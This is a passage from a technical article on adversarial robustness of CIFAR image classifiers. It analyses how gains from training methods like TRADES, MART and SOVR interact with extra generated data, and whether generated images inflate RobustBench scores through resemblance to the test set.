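| TRADES | 51.91% | 59.45% | 7.54 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| MART | 51.93% | 58.25% | 6.32 | 1.13 | −0.16 |

External images add six to eight points under every method. TRADES keeps its one-point gain when they are added, with an interaction of only −0.07. MART matches TRADES on the original images but loses its whole gain when external images are added, with an interaction of −1.29.

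The MART result is unlikely to be due to chance. Over ten runs, plain adversarial training varied by ±0.23 points without external images and ±0.25 with them. If single runs of the other methods vary about as much, the interaction has a standard deviation of roughly 0.36 points. The TRADES interaction is well within one standard deviation, and the MART interaction is more than three standard deviations. The comparison slightly favours the new methods, because Gowal and colleagues normally trained two models per setting and kept the one that did better on held-out images, whereas the baseline figures are averages. This selection can add at most about 0.14 points.

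The runs with external images also had twice the training budget, so longer training may explain part of the data gain. It does not confound either method gain, because all three methods had the same budget within each column. However, the longer training, as well as the images, could have contributed to MART's interaction.

### What happened to MART

One explanation is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients point an attacker in unhelpful directions, so simple attacks fail even though successful perturbations exist. Gowal and colleagues found that MART tends to cause moderate gradient masking. In the most extreme case, a WRN-70-16 trained with MART and external images had 71.08% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack but 60.63% against their full set of attacks. They also used PGD for early stopping, so masking may have led them to keep the wrong checkpoint.

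Later experiments without additional data did not reproduce MART's 1.13-point gain on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the method had little advantage there to begin with. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained a WRN-28-10 three times with each method on CIFAR-10 alone. MART led plain adversarial training by 2.66 points against ten-step PGD but trailed it by 0.07 under AutoAttack. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, measured 50.44% for MART on a WRN-34-10 and 51.9% for plain adversarial training. MART did better on other datasets, beating plain training by 1.3 points on SVHN in Kanai and colleagues' experiments and by 1.07 points on TinyImageNet in Wang, Ye and colleagues' experiments.

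TRADES has kept its advantage over plain adversarial training when more data is used. On the original CIFAR-10 images, its lead was 0.92 points in experiments by Wang, Ye and colleagues and 0.8 to 1.0 points in those by Kanai and colleagues.

### Gains that came from weak baselines

A method's measured gain depends on the baseline, and baselines in this field have often been poor. Failing to use early stopping is enough to make one poor. Rice and colleagues found that robust error rose by between 6.6 and 8.2 points from the best checkpoint to the end of training on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A paper that compared its method's best checkpoint with the baseline's last one could therefore report a gain of seven or eight points even if the method had no effect.

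Other training settings besides early stopping were also neglected. Among RobustBench's CIFAR-10 entries that use a WRN-34-20 without additional images, the early-stopped model by Rice and colleagues has 53.42% robust accuracy, and hypersphere embedding has 53.74%. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang and colleagues, 2021), which is about training settings rather than a new loss, reached 54.39%. Gowal and colleagues reached 56.82% with TRADES and a collection of small changes.

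Weight averaging was among those changes. At every training step, it updates a second copy of the weights, $\theta'$, by

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

with $\tau$ slightly below 1, and the finished classifier uses $\theta'$. This costs almost nothing, and it had been common in ordinary training for years. On the original CIFAR-10 images it added 1.41 points to plain adversarial training, more than TRADES did. With external images it added 0.73.

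The same kind of tuning raises scores when there is plenty of data. Carmon and colleagues' WRN-28-10 entry scores 59.53%. Gowal and colleagues' entry scores 62.76% with the same network, the TRADES loss and external images from the same collection. In separate tests on plain adversarial training with external images, weight averaging added 0.73 points, a smoother activation function (SiLU) added 1.13, and a larger share of external images in each batch added 0.95. These gains add up to 2.81 points, most of the 3.23-point gap. If a new loss were introduced with all three changes and compared with the older entry, nearly three points of improvement would be wrongly credited to the loss.

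The choice of external images can affect robust accuracy as much as a method does. When Gowal and colleagues rebuilt the set of 500,000 images with a different labelling classifier, robust accuracy rose by 0.71 points.

### Matched pairs on the leaderboard

A few entries on the leaderboard use the same network and the same number of generated images, so the method seems to be the main difference between them. Three WRN-28-10 entries used one million generated images. *Fixing Data Augmentation*, by Rebuffi and colleagues, has 60.73% with TRADES, *Helper-based Adversarial Training* (2021) has 60.97%, and *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) has 61.04%. These results differ by at most 0.31 points, although both later papers present a new method.

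Other entries from these papers can be paired in the same way. The next table uses figures from the RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and gives each later entry's difference from the matching one by Rebuffi and colleagues.

| Later method | Dataset and network | Change in robust accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper-based | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | +0.24 | +0.83 |
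| Helper-based | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | +0.43 | +3.33 |
| Helper-based | CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | +0.38 | +4.63 |
| Proper definition | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | +0.31 | +1.28 |
| Proper definition | CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | −0.85 | +0.47 |
| Proper definition | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | −0.98 | +1.25 |
| Proper definition | CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | −1.59 | +2.00 |

Clean accuracy rises in all seven pairs, which fits the titles of both papers, as each is about the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Helper-based training also gains a little robust accuracy every time. The other method gains robust accuracy in one pair and loses it in three, so its lead on the CIFAR-10 WRN-28-10 is weak evidence of which method is more robust. Both methods mainly improve clean accuracy, which a list sorted by robust accuracy doesn't take into account.

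Two closer pairs use more images. Each consists of a TRADES model from the 2023 paper by Wang, Pang and colleagues and a WRN-28-10 trained with the newer decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss. On CIFAR-10 with 20 million images, the TRADES model scores 67.31% and the model trained with the newer loss scores 67.73%, a lead of 0.42 points. On CIFAR-100 with 50 million images, the scores are 38.77% and 39.18%, a lead of 0.41 points.

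Whether such differences mean anything depends on how much training varies from run to run. If single runs have standard deviation $s$, the difference between an average of $n_1$ runs and an average of $n_2$ runs has standard deviation

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

Published values of $s$ for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 include 0.12 points (Wang, Pang and colleagues, five runs), 0.23 and 0.25 (the ten-run series above) and 0.39 (Rebuffi and colleagues, ten runs without generated images). Each leaderboard entry is one trained model, so two standard deviations of the difference between two entries is about 0.34 points at the smallest of these values and 1.10 at the largest. The 0.24 and 0.31 at the top of each method's rows are below even 0.34. The 0.42 exceeds two standard deviations only if $s$ is close to 0.12.

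Reruns by other groups point to the larger values. Kanai and colleagues used public code to train TRADES with a million DDPM images three times and got 60.13% ± 0.5, compared with 60.73% on the leaderboard. For another method, they averaged 55.6%, compared with a published score of 56.17%. They could not reproduce the published results even though they had not changed the code, and they suspect this is because they reported averages. If so, some leaderboard entries come from luckier runs, and a half-point gap between two papers may be due to luck alone.

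The paired entries are also less closely matched than they appear, because their generators, training lengths and activation functions may differ. At least one pair is known to differ in augmentation, since the WRN-70-16 by Rebuffi and colleagues used CutMix. Their version without it scored 63.58%, and using that score would reduce the 0.85-point loss in the table to 0.23 points.

### The decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss

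The 20-million pair is the best controlled one on the list, because its newer half comes from a group that reused the older half's code. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, began with the Kullback–Leibler term of TRADES. They proved that this term has the same gradients as a sum of two simpler losses:

$$\frac{\alpha}{4}\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\,\big(\Delta_{jk}-\Delta'_{jk}\big)^2 \;-\; \beta\sum_j s_j \log s'_j \qquad \text{with } \alpha=\beta=1$$

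Here $s_j$ and $s'_j$ are the probabilities of class $j$ for the clean and the perturbed image, $\Delta_{jk}$ and $\Delta'_{jk}$ are the differences between the raw scores of classes $j$ and $k$, and $w_{jk} = s_j s_k$. For the gradients to match, training has to treat $w_{jk}$, $\Delta'_{jk}$ and the $s_j$ in the last sum as constants.

Writing the loss this way suggested two changes. The first lets gradients pass through $\Delta'_{jk}$ as well. The second computes the weights $w_{jk}$ from the average prediction for the image's class instead of the prediction for that image, so a badly wrong prediction no longer distorts the image's own loss. On CIFAR-100 without additional images, the original loss gave 30.29%, the first change 30.42%, and both together 31.91%. Nearly all of the 1.62-point gain comes from the class averages.

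For the runs with generated images, Cui and colleagues kept the training configuration of Wang, Pang and colleagues and replaced only the loss. On CIFAR-100 with 50 million images, this raised robust accuracy by 0.35 points, from 38.83% to 39.18%. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025) smoothed the weights further in a follow-up, *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, and reached 39.37%, a gain of 0.54 points over the same baseline. These gains are between a fifth and a third of what the loss gained on the original images.

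The gain also falls as a share of the baseline's errors, from 2.3% to between 0.6% and 0.9%, so less room for improvement does not explain the drop.

On CIFAR-10 with 20 million images, the gain in the paper is 0.44 points. The newer figure is an average of three runs, while the baseline is probably the published result of a single run, since it is identical to the leaderboard's figure. The gain is about three standard deviations from zero if $s$ is 0.12, but only one and a half if $s$ is 0.25. Without additional images, the new loss reaches 57.09% on a WRN-34-10, which is 0.92 points above the nearest published baseline of 56.17%. Part of that gain may come from a schedule of slowly growing perturbations, which Cui and colleagues used but the baseline did not.

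Each of these comparisons changes more than the loss and the data. The runs without generated images used a WRN-34-10 for 200 epochs and also used adversarial weight perturbation, while the runs with generated images used a WRN-28-10 and, on CIFAR-10, a recipe that had run for 2,400 epochs. The interaction is therefore between the new loss and all of these changes together.

A smaller comparison in the same paper avoids most of this problem. Cui and colleagues list their loss and a rival method, ACAT, on the same WRN-34-10, once with basic image distortions and once with AutoAugment. On CIFAR-10, their lead over ACAT is 1.73 points with the basic distortions and 0.57 with AutoAugment. On CIFAR-100, it falls from 1.68 to 1.23. Richer distortions can therefore close part of the gap between two methods without adding any images.

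### A loss that keeps its gain

SOVR, a method by Kanai and colleagues, behaves differently. They developed it after investigating why MART and several similar methods, which concentrate on images near the decision boundary, do badly under AutoAttack. They looked at the margin, the gap between a network's raw score for the correct class and its highest score for a wrong one. They found that these methods mostly shrank the large margins of easy images, without increasing the small margins of difficult ones.

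SOVR instead changes the loss for the difficult images. In each batch it picks out a share of them, 30% or 40% in most of the CIFAR-10 runs, and replaces the usual cross-entropy with a one-versus-the-rest loss,

$$\ell(z,y) = -z_y + \sum_k \log\big(1+e^{z_k}\big)$$

where $z_k$ is the raw score of class $k$ and $y$ the correct class. In a simplified problem where training moves the scores directly, they proved that margins eventually grow twice as large under this loss as under cross-entropy, however heavily one weights the cross-entropy. In real adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.87.

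SOVR raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points (from 51.9% to 53.1%) on a WRN-34-10 without additional images, and by 1.6 points (from 59.3% to 60.9%) on a WRN-28-10 with a million DDPM images. Combining SOVR with TRADES gave 0.4 points over TRADES alone without generated images and about 0.8 with them. There is no sign that either gain shrank with the generated images, but three runs per setting are too few to show that either grew, especially as the baseline with generated images varied by ±0.9.

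Two details slightly weaken this result. Kanai and colleagues chose new values for SOVR's own settings when they added the generated images, and they chose checkpoints by accuracy on the test images. They used the same checkpoint rule for the baselines, so it probably explains little of the difference.

### Which gains shrink

The next table collects the comparisons that cover both conditions. All are for CIFAR-10 unless marked, and gains are in points of robust accuracy.

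| Method, compared with | Source | Additional images | Gain without | Gain with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, plain training | Gowal and colleagues | 500,000 external | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| TRADES, plain training | Kanai and colleagues | 1M generated | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| SOVR, plain training | Kanai and colleagues | 1M generated | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| SOVR with TRADES, TRADES | Kanai and colleagues | 1M generated | 0.4 | 0.8 |
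| Weight averaging, none | Gowal and colleagues | 500,000 external | 1.41 | 0.73 |
| Training at 9.6/255, at 8/255 | Gowal and colleagues | 500,000 external | 1.01 | 0.36 |
| Decoupled KL, TRADES (CIFAR-100) | Cui and colleagues | 50M generated | 1.62 | 0.35 |
| MART, plain training | Gowal and colleagues | 500,000 external | 1.13 | −0.16 |
| TRADES with cross-entropy attack, TRADES | Gowal and colleagues | 500,000 external | 0.85 | −0.47 |

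The method in the last row uses the usual cross-entropy loss to find perturbations during training but still minimises the TRADES loss. It was the best of six combinations on CIFAR-10 alone but second best with external images. A group that chose its method on CIFAR-10 alone and then added data would have missed the best combination.

Adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, shows a similar pattern on the leaderboard. Without additional images, its WRN-34-10 entry is 3.09 points above the original TRADES entry. With external images, its WRN-28-10 entry is only 0.51 points above Carmon and colleagues' entry. But the original TRADES entry is a weak baseline, so 3.09 points probably overstates the method's gain without additional images.

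Overfitting explains most of these cases. Additional images help largely by preventing robust overfitting, so a method that works the same way adds less when they are used. Weight averaging is one such method. Gowal and colleagues observed that it keeps robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point matters less. CutMix also fits this explanation, since it lost most of its gain when Rebuffi and colleagues added images. By contrast, according to Kanai and colleagues, SOVR works mainly by reducing underfitting, which lowers the error on the training images. More data does not solve underfitting and may make it worse, since the network has more to fit.

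The explanation is plausible but comes after the fact, and nine comparisons with different networks and budgets cannot settle it. It is easy to test, though. If a new method narrows the gap between training and test robustness, its gain should shrink with generated images, and if it improves robustness on the training images, the gain should last. One result outside the table agrees with this. The SiLU activation function, which changes the network rather than the training method, added 0.8 points without external images and 1.13 with them.

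### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some of the newest work reports results only without extra data. Wang, Ye and colleagues tested their method, RAAT, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet without additional images, and they describe leaving out such images as "a conventional fairness assumption" in adversarial training. The convention makes sense for comparing methods with each other, but it gives no value for $M_1$, the gain that someone training a leading model would want to know.

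RAAT applies weaker perturbations to images near the decision boundary and adds a term that makes the network's predictions change evenly between two distorted copies of the same image. On a WRN-28-10, its stronger version reached 52.10% on CIFAR-10, against 51.88% for TRADES. Each method was run three times, and the 0.22-point difference is about as large as its standard deviation. The gains over TRADES are much clearer on CIFAR-100 (0.81 points) and TinyImageNet (2.10 points).

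The theory behind RAAT is a reason to test whether its gains survive with additional data. Wang, Ye and colleagues prove that, in the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues, a method of this type can close the gap between ordinary and robust classification with about $\sqrt{d}$ unlabelled examples. In the proof, these examples are new draws from the distribution, but the experiments follow the convention and use distorted copies of the training images instead. If the consistency term works as a substitute for missing data, generated images could provide much of the same benefit and leave the term with little to add. An experiment with a million published DDPM images would show whether this happens.

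Gains between successive methods are also small. For a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Wang, Ye and colleagues list robust accuracies of 50.72% for ReBAT (2023), 50.75% for RPAT and 51.65% for a version of RAAT built on ReBAT. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) designed RPAT, an earlier method from the same group, to make a network's internal response change smoothly as a perturbation grows. RPAT is meant to improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but it beats ReBAT by only 0.03 points of robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by 0.18 and 0.30 points of clean accuracy, respectively.

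Weak baselines are also still in use. The 51.65% model is the best of the twelve in its table and has 82.76% clean accuracy. The table omits a 2022 ResNet-18 from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, which RobustBench lists at 52.48% robust and 85.71% clean accuracy, also without additional images. The two networks are close variants, but their training budgets may differ.

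### How additional images hide a better method

On a single ranked list, an entry that uses the baseline method with additional images beats one that uses the better method without them whenever

$$A_{0,1} > A_{1,0}, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad D > M_0$$

Extra data adds between about six and more than twelve points on CIFAR-10, while the largest method gain over a well-tuned baseline in the table above is under two. The condition therefore nearly always holds, and the order of two such entries carries no information about their methods.

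The decoupled loss is a clear example because it outperformed TRADES both with and without additional images in the same paper. On the CIFAR-100 list, its entry without additional images ranks 16th, with 31.91%. A TRADES model with a smaller network and 50 million generated images ranks fifth, with 38.77%. Someone who knew only the ranking would conclude that TRADES is the better loss by almost seven points.

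Plain adversarial training, the oldest method in this comparison, dates from 2018 and can benefit in the same way. Gowal and colleagues got 58.41% from it on a WRN-28-10 with half a million external images. That is higher than the best CIFAR-10 entry without additional images, which has 58.09% on a larger network.

Ranking models trained on different amounts of data disadvantages new methods most. The 2026 model that scored 51.65% would enter the CIFAR-10 list in 71st place. The PreActResNet-18 that Rebuffi and colleagues trained in 2021, with TRADES and a million generated images, is in 53rd with 56.66%. Adding those images to the newer method might put it ahead or might make no difference, and we can't tell which from its rank.

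Comparing only entries with many images removes this problem, but the remaining method gains among them are around 0.4 points, close to the variation between runs. With the 138-hour WRN-28-10 recipe, testing such a gain with three runs of the new method and three of its baseline would take almost five weeks on four A100 GPUs. Few groups will do this for such a small difference, which may partly explain why so many papers stay with the original images.

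### Methods for scarce data

A method whose gain disappears with 50 million images may still be useful on datasets where generated data helps less. Generated data helps a lot on CIFAR-10 because diffusion models imitate CIFAR-10 very well. On TinyImageNet, data from a generator trained only on the benchmark's own images raised robust accuracy by just 1.84 points, and a good method helps about as much. RAAT's stronger version beat plain adversarial training there by 2.12 points on the same type of network, from 20.00% to 22.12%.

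Gowal and colleagues had already reached 21.56% on TinyImageNet without generated images in 2021. Against that model, the best-tuned older one, RAAT's lead falls from 2.12 points to 0.56.

Such methods are most useful when a generator has too few images to learn from, or when a group lacks the compute to train one and then run a classifier for thousands of epochs. Weight averaging helps in either case, even if its gain shrinks with more data. But papers usually present these methods as improvements to adversarial training in general. A crossed experiment with one million images, which are free to download for CIFAR-10, would show whether the gain is general or limited to scarce data.

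## Similarity between generated images and the test set

Generated images help on CIFAR-10 because they resemble CIFAR-10 images, including those in the test set. Pan and colleagues argue that the resemblance is close enough to inflate RobustBench scores. If so, part of the leaderboard gain from extra data would disappear on new photographs.

Pan and colleagues compare images in feature space, using the numerical descriptions that a neural network computes rather than raw pixels. They find that large generated sets are significantly more similar to the test set than the original training set is. The test images that benefit most from generated data also have the highest similarity scores. Training on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, gave robustness comparable to training on all of them. They conclude that models "effectively train on near-duplicates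 of test instances".

They attribute the similarity to random sampling on a very large scale, not to a fault in any generator. A rough calculation supports this. If images vary in $k$ independent ways, the distance from a test image to the nearest of $n$ randomly drawn images shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$n^{-1/k}$$

If $k = 25$, for example, increasing the number of generated images from 50,000 to 50 million reduces the distance from a test image to the nearest one by about 24%. Fifty million new photographs would have the same effect, so the greater similarity is not by itself evidence of leakage from the test set.

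### Nearest neighbours in feature space

In 2021, Gowal and colleagues compared generated images with the CIFAR-10 training and test sets. For each of 10,000 generated images, they found the most similar image in a pool of 10,000 training images, the 10,000 test images and the other 9,999 generated images. To measure similarity, they took each image's 2,048 outputs from a late layer of Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, reduced them to 100 numbers and calculated the distances between images. They did the same for distorted training images, including some made with mixup, which blends two images into one.

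| Source of the 10,000 images | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to another image from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixup | 90.34% | 3.91% | 5.75% |
| CutMix | 60.30% | 7.40% | 32.30% |
| Gaussian for each class | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% |

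A perfect generator would score one third in each column. Its samples would be fresh draws from the distribution that produced the training and test images, so the nearest neighbour of any image in the pool of 30,000 would be equally likely to come from each group. A generator that only repeated its training images would score close to 100%, 0% and 0% if the pool contained the whole training set.

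DDPM comes closest to the ideal. Its samples are somewhat too similar to each other, but they are as close to test images as to training images. The difference between 29.29% and 29.17% is 12 images, less than the difference of about 76 that chance alone would typically produce. A generator that had copied test images would have a surplus in the test column, and no row has a surplus larger than chance could explain.

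StyleGAN2's training share is slightly larger, by 91 images, which Gowal and colleagues read as a sign of slight memorisation, although a difference of that size is also within the range of chance. They found a clearer imbalance when they repeated the count with LPIPS, a measure of perceived similarity based on a different network. By that measure, 31.20% of DDPM samples were nearest to a training image and 26.39% to a test image, a difference of about six standard deviations. So if the samples are closer to either set, it is the CIFAR-10 training set, which the generator learned from.

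They also measured the share of test images that were the closest test image to at least one sample. This share was 49.10% for the 10,000 DDPM samples and 52.27% for the same number of real training images. DDPM images therefore do not cover the test set better than real ones, which is further reason to think that the high similarity in large generated sets comes mostly from their size.

### Why resemblance does not bias the score

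A test score is meant to estimate how a classifier would do on new images from the same source. Let $f$ be the trained classifier, $T$ the test set and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of real images. If nobody used $T$ in building $f$, and $T$ is a random sample from $\mathcal{D}$ independent of the training set, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{robust accuracy of } f \text{ on } T \,\big|\, f\big] \;=\; \text{robust accuracy of } f \text{ on } \mathcal{D}$$

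If the generator was trained only on the training set, a model's score on the test set $T$ is right on average, however much the training images resemble those in $T$. The generator produces close matches for some test images, but it would produce equally close matches for the next 10,000 photographs from the same source. For a model with 70% robust accuracy, the random error from having only 10,000 test images has a standard deviation of 0.46 percentage points.

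Test images that resemble generated images may also benefit more because they are typical of their class, like a car seen from the side against a plain background. Any large sample contains many such images, and a classifier learns most where it has the most examples. To check this, one could score each test image's similarity to a second generated set that the classifier never trained on. If those scores predicted the benefit just as well, the cause would be how typical the image is rather than a particular near-copy in the training data.

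The 1% experiment is harder to interpret because choosing images by their closeness to test images uses the test set. The classifier trained on the chosen 1% therefore doesn't satisfy the condition above, and its score may be too high. Its score matches that of the classifier trained on the full set, which does satisfy the condition. This is evidence that someone could raise a score by selecting training images this way, but it doesn't show that the ordinary entries, which made no such selection, have inflated scores.

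It is also unsurprising that 1% of a very large set provides much of the gain. In the 400-epoch runs by Wang and colleagues, 500,000 generated images, chosen without reference to the test set, produced more than four-fifths of the gain from 50 million.

Some generated images are also better for training than others. Sehwag and colleagues used a network trained to tell generated images from real ones to rank six million DDPM images by realism, and divided them into ten groups of 600,000. They then trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the CIFAR-10 training images. The most realistic groups gave the highest robust accuracy, by up to four points. Images chosen for closeness to the test set are probably also realistic, which would help on any test set.

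Splitting the test set would separate the benefit of good training data from the benefit of test-set leakage. A researcher could choose the 1% of generated images by similarity to one half of the test images, then measure robust accuracy on both halves. If accuracy were the same on both, the benefit would come from the chosen images being good training data. If accuracy were higher on the half used for selection, the difference would measure how much information about those test images had leaked through the selection.

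### Ways that test information could leak

The argument above assumes that the test set is independent of everything used to build the classifier. This isn't quite true for CIFAR-10, for several reasons.

The CIFAR training and test sets overlap. Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's have duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set. A generator that learns from these duplicates can produce images very close to the test images. On CIFAR-10, this could account for at most 3.3 points of the data gain, and only if the model trained without generated images got every affected test image wrong. But that model also trains on the duplicates. If it already classifies half of the affected test images correctly under attack, the limit falls to about 1.7 points, which is small compared with a data gain of nine or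 more. On CIFAR-100, the same assumption gives a limit of five points, which is too high to rule out a substantial effect.

Generators can also memorise training images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) recovered more than a thousand CIFAR-10 training images from the output of diffusion models. A copy gives the classifier nothing new, since the original is already in its training set. Memorisation therefore matters mainly when the copied image has a duplicate in the test set, because repeated copies would give that image extra weight in training.

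The nearest-neighbour count is a weak test for memorisation. The pool contained only a fifth of the training images, so it would include a copy's original only one time in five. If a share $m$ of the DDPM samples were copies, the training column would exceed the test column by about $0.2m$. Within two standard deviations, the Inception figures are compatible with up to about 8% copies. The LPIPS figures would imply about 24%, but exact copies would show up under both measures, so much of the LPIPS imbalance must come from looser similarity, perhaps shared colours or textures.

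Companies that sell synthetic personal data use a similar comparison. They treat the data as safe if the synthetic records lie no closer to the training records than held-out records do. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023) finds these checks inadequate. An average over thousands of samples can look right even when a few of them are copies.

Researchers' choices can also let the test set influence results. Gowal and colleagues used held-out images to choose checkpoints and models, but they compared mixes of original and generated images by robust accuracy on the test set. Picking the highest score favours settings that did well by chance. If ten settings were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.39 points, as in the ten-run series without generated images, the highest score would exceed the average by about 0.6 points. That is small compared with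 DDPM's gain of 6.29 points, but it is about two-thirds of the 0.93-point gain from Gaussian blurs.

Since 2021, research groups across the field have also adopted the generators and settings that gave good results on the same 10,000 test images, and nobody knows exactly how much this has raised scores. Testing on new images would reveal this effect, along with the other leaks.

### Scores on new test images

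CIFAR-10.1 is such a set, with 2,000 new images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested hundreds of robust CIFAR-10 models on it and on three other sets of new images: CIFAR-10.2, from the same collection; CINIC, which uses shrunken ImageNet photographs; and CIFAR10-R, which has artistic renditions of the objects. It used a faster attack than AutoAttack, with results generally within half a point of AutoAttack's.

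A straight-line fit predicts robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 from robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an $R^2$ of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The $R^2$ is also 0.99 for CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC, and 0.93 for the renditions. Among only the strongest models, those whose clean and robust accuracies add up to at least 140%, it is still 0.97 for CIFAR-10.1. The ranking on CIFAR-10 therefore reflects real differences between models.

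A good fit does not rule out modest inflation for one type of model, which could sit slightly below the line without changing $R^2$ much. To look for this, Li and colleagues use effective robustness, the amount by which a model beats the line:

$$R'(f) = R_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(R_{\text{CIFAR-10}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the fitted line. $R_{\text{shifted}}$ is an average that gives half its weight to the four sets of new images and half to images corrupted by effects such as noise, blur or fog.

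A WRN-70-16 trained without additional images has 57.24% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 35.90% on the shifted sets. Generated images raise these figures to 66.24% and 42.76%, and external photographs raise them to 66.03% and 42.58%. Effective robustness is 0.30 points without additional images, 0.74 with generated images and 0.71 with external photographs. The gain from generated images carries over to the shifted sets slightly better than the linear fit predicts, and about as well as the gain from external photographs.

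Suppose that resemblance to the test set added $b$ points on CIFAR-10 and nothing on new images. The corrupted images are altered copies of CIFAR-10's test images, so scores on them would probably rise too, and the shortfall would appear only on the new images, which make up the other half of the average. Each point on CIFAR-10 normally comes with 0.64 points on the new images, so the model would fall about $0.32b$ below the line. Three points of inflation would lower its effective robustness by about one point, and the model with generated images shows no such loss.

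This model used 100 million DDPM images. Li and colleagues also tested newer models trained on EDM images, and the same calculation works with their published figures. The table covers models trained with TRADES or plain adversarial training. Except for the three versions above, the values in the last column come from the line implied by those versions' figures.

| Model | Additional images | CIFAR-10 | Shifted sets | Effective robustness |
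|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | none | 52.68% | 31.68% | −0.7 |
| Rice and colleagues | none | 53.52% | 32.07% | −0.9 |
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | none | 57.24% | 35.90% | +0.3 |
| Carmon and colleagues | external | 59.80% | 36.74% | −0.7 |
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | external | 66.03% | 42.58% | +0.7 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | external | 66.79% | 42.60% | +0.2 |
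| Rebuffi and colleagues | DDPM | 64.82% | 41.43% | +0.4 |
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | DDPM | 66.24% | 42.76% | +0.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | EDM | 67.34% | 42.34% | −0.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | EDM | 70.76% | 44.49% | −0.8 |

The models trained on DDPM images are above the line, and the two trained on EDM images are below it. Going from the DDPM version of the WRN-70-16 to the EDM version adds 4.52 points on CIFAR-10 but only 1.73 on the shifted sets, where the line predicts 3.2. This is the best evidence in these figures for Pan and colleagues' concern. If the whole 0.8-point deficit came from resemblance to the test set, it would mean a little over two points of inflation.

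The deficit has other possible explanations, though. Two of the three models without additional images are about as far below the line, so a deficit of this size is not unusual. The deficit could also come from the corrupted half of the average, where some models do badly for unrelated reasons. For example, the WRN-28-10 entry for helper-based training loses 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, while the average model loses nine. A ResNet-18 trained by the same method, also with generated images, doesn't have this problem.

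Even with two points taken off, the EDM model would have over 68% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 11 points more than the WRN-70-16 without additional images. Testing both on CIFAR-10.1 alone would be a more direct check, but it has only 2,000 images, so each score would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and an inflation of a point or two would be hard to detect.

The comparison with external images may also be biased, because those images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, as do CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. Carmon and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the CIFAR-10 test images from their set, but it may still contain some images from the two newer test sets. Any such overlap would favour the models trained on external data, yet the DDPM model matches them.

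## Other ways to compare entries

Some researchers already make narrower comparisons than a single ranked list allows. They use separate lists, fix the network and training budget, or test on other images and attacks. No leaderboard seems to require a shared pool of generated images or a crossed baseline, so the versions of both described below are proposals based on published experiments.

### Separate lists by data source

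In 2021, Gowal and colleagues listed the top five CIFAR-10 leaderboard models trained without external data separately from the top five trained with it. Versions of the same WRN-70-16 model from one research group led both lists, with 57.14% robust accuracy without external data and 65.87% with it. The 8.73-point gap therefore came mostly from the extra data.

Wang and colleagues made the same split in 2023 with an "External" column. By then the leader without external data had 66.11% robust accuracy and the leader with it had 66.58%. The gap had shrunk to 0.47 points because the leader without external data used 100 million generated images. Today the split needs a third list, for generated images. Adding one would take little work, since the marks and footnotes on RobustBench already separate the three classes. But entries on the same list could still differ in network, training budget,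 generator and number of images.

Separate lists also depend on accurate flags. To compare robust models with ordinary ones, Bunzel calculated each reference accuracy twice, once over all ordinary models and once over only those listed as using no extra data. The restriction lowered the median from 98.90% to 98.70% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.95% to 90.00% on CIFAR-100. The best accuracy did not change on any dataset, which is suspicious. The best ImageNet accuracy belongs to CoCa, a model trained on billions of outside images, so the filter evidently missed it.

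Comparing models with similar architectures made a much larger difference. The average robust CIFAR-10 model has 12.01 points less clean accuracy than the best ordinary model, but only 7.59 points less than an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture.

### A shared pool of generated images

A leaderboard could publish one set of labelled, generated images and require every entry to train on it together with the original images. Many groups already reuse published sets. For example, Gowal and colleagues released theirs so that researchers could avoid using 80 Million Tiny Images.

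The 400-epoch runs by Wang and colleagues suggest how large the pool should be:

| Generated images | Best robust accuracy | Change by the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | −6.86 |
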